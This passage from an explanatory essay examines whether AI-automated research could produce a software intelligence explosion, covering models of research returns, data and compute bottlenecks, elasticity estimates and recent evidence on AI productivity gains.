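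The arithmetic is right and matches the Davidson and Houlden model, where a constant slowdown reduces *a* but does not change *r*. But "the same handicap" can mean several things. The next table shows the effect of three kinds of handicap on a series in which each step takes half as long as the one before.

| Months needed for each step | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No handicap | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 15 |
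| Every step takes 50% longer | 12 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 22.5 |
| Every step takes 2 months longer | 10 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 23 |
| The first step takes 50% longer, and the multiplier doubles each time | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 48 |

Forethought's conclusion holds for the second row. In the third row, the handicap is the same number of months at every step, so no step can take less than two months, and acceleration fades. Waiting for a real-world experiment or a fixed-length training run has this effect. In the last row, the handicap grows as fast as the underlying progress, so there is no acceleration.

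The higher *r* is, the more the handicap would have to grow to cancel the acceleration. At 1.2, the model's pace rises by only about a quarter over the first order of magnitude of efficiency, so the handicap would have to grow by a quarter over that range. At 2.4, it would have to grow more than two and a half times. The equal-handicap argument is therefore safe if returns are high. Near the median, it holds only if the difficulty of making good data stays almost constant as AI moves further beyond human examples. The experiments with self-made tasks don't settle whether it would, although their gains usually shrank with practice.

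A source of improvement may also run out, rather than just take more work. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, think that filtering pretraining text is probably a one-time boost, but that AI might help supply the material used later in training. If two-thirds of past efficiency gains came from better data, as in the small-model experiments, and half of those data gains stopped, the same growth in research effort would produce a third less total progress. In the simplest case, *r* would also fall by a third, from 1.2 to 0.8, and the explosion would slow down from the start.

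Forethought also describes how *r* could go up. If data gets gradually harder to improve as it approaches the human ceiling, past trends already include a growing drag, which would stop growing once AI passed the ceiling. Forethought considers this less likely because extracting existing data and constructing new data seem to be different kinds of work.

### When experiments run short

Many sceptics put more weight on compute than on data. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, by Erdil and Barnett, argues that research needs both ideas and experimental results, and that more of one can't fully replace the other.

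Economists measure how easily labour can replace experiments with the elasticity of substitution. Davidson and Houlden assume a value of 1, which means that multiplying labour by ten always raises research input by a fixed factor, however few experiments there are. Below 1, adding labour without more experiments eventually achieves almost nothing. Erdil and Barnett know of no good estimate for AI research, so they use 0.7, an estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing. With that value, they say, a software explosion would die out before efficiency had improved tenfold.

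The difference is large even if labour and experiments start out equally important.

| Increase in research labour, with experiments fixed | Research input if the elasticity is 1 | Research input if the elasticity is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 2.4 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 3.7 times |
| 1,000 times | 32 times | 4.5 times |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 5.0 times |

In the right-hand column, adding AI researchers can raise research input at most fivefold, however many are added, so the median speed-up of eight would be impossible. Shared learning between copies wouldn't help much, because it makes labour more productive when labour is already plentiful.

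More efficient learning could help much more. Suppose a better curriculum let the same chips run ten times as many experiments. With an elasticity of 1, that would raise research input 3.2 times. With 0.7, it would raise the ceiling on research input from 5 to 50. So the two routes to faster learning look alike in Davidson and Houlden's list but have very different value if experiments are the bottleneck. But this gain depends on researchers running the extra experiments. The most important experiments often use about as much compute as training a leading model, and a developer may prefer to use an efficiency gain to train a better model at the same cost.

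Manufacturing may be a poor guide to research. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how well labour and compute replace each other in AI research itself in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive. Forethought does not find the compute-bottleneck objection convincing in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that both sides rely on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise.

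A fixed stock of chips could also make new algorithms less valuable, because some show their advantage only in larger training runs. Forethought concedes that *r* would halve if progress were half as fast without growing training compute, and that this could plausibly prevent an explosion. Halving 1.2 gives 0.6, well below the threshold. But Davidson and Houlden had already cut *r* by almost half to allow for a fixed scale of hardware, so halving their final figure would count much of the same effect twice.

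Cunningham and colleagues add that developers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they expected more chips every year. If their compute stopped growing, they would have reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, which might include better curricula.

### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the feedback directly. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On past data, the index rises about 6.5 points whenever training efficiency rises 2.7-fold. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

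(return to research) × (gain in research effort per index point) × 6.5 > 1

The return to research plays the same role as *r*. It is set to about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. With that value, each extra point on the index must raise research effort by at least 15%.

To see whether it does, Cunningham and colleagues compared two Claude models released more than a year apart and 16 points apart on the index. When the first came out, the benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. More recently, Anthropic's staff reported that using Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is 9% per point, which is below the threshold. The reported gain would have had to be at least ninefold to pass it, and the researchers think the staff very likely overestimated even the fourfold gain.

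The threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. Repeating the calculation with other cited estimates of that rate, and the same growth in research inputs, gives very different thresholds.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times (small models, pretraining only) | About 42% |
| 3 times (the figure they use) | About 15% |
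| 10 times (all stages of training) | About 7% |

If the highest estimate is right, even 9% is enough, and the feedback may already be self-sustaining. If progress on a fixed stock of chips is closer to the first row, the feedback is far from self-sustaining. These estimates include gains from better data. A one-time gain from filtering data can therefore raise the measured growth rate and lower the estimated threshold without making the next gain any easier.

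Cunningham and colleagues also explain how real acceleration could be a temporary "growth spurt". Suppose generating practice tasks takes 20% of a developer's compute and AI reduces that to zero. Total compute use falls by a fifth, and further progress on task generation can't reduce it any more. Other improvements also have low limits. In the earlier example of choosing practice tasks by difficulty, 35% of randomly chosen tasks gave a useful comparison, so even perfect selection would raise the yield less than threefold. Improvements like these could speed up research for a few months, after which its pace would be limited by whatever AI hadn't improved.

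There is some evidence that AI agents quickly run out of easy improvements. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their gains roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors' labour cost about $2,500 for each further 1% improvement. The agents' results come from a single run. Still, if a thousand copies all find the same easy improvements and then get stuck, sharing them won't get the copies much further.

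In a fuller version of the model, more capable AI also earns money for chips and generates data, which would include experience from deployed copies. The strength of these economic loops adds to that of the research loop, so the research loop doesn't have to reach the threshold alone. The economic loops are slower because they depend on customers and factories, but they could sustain acceleration when software research falls short.

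Research effort per index point also seems to be rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. A note for METR (2026) by two of the paper's authors describes their calibration as very loose. They don't find the evidence for any proposed bottleneck overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.
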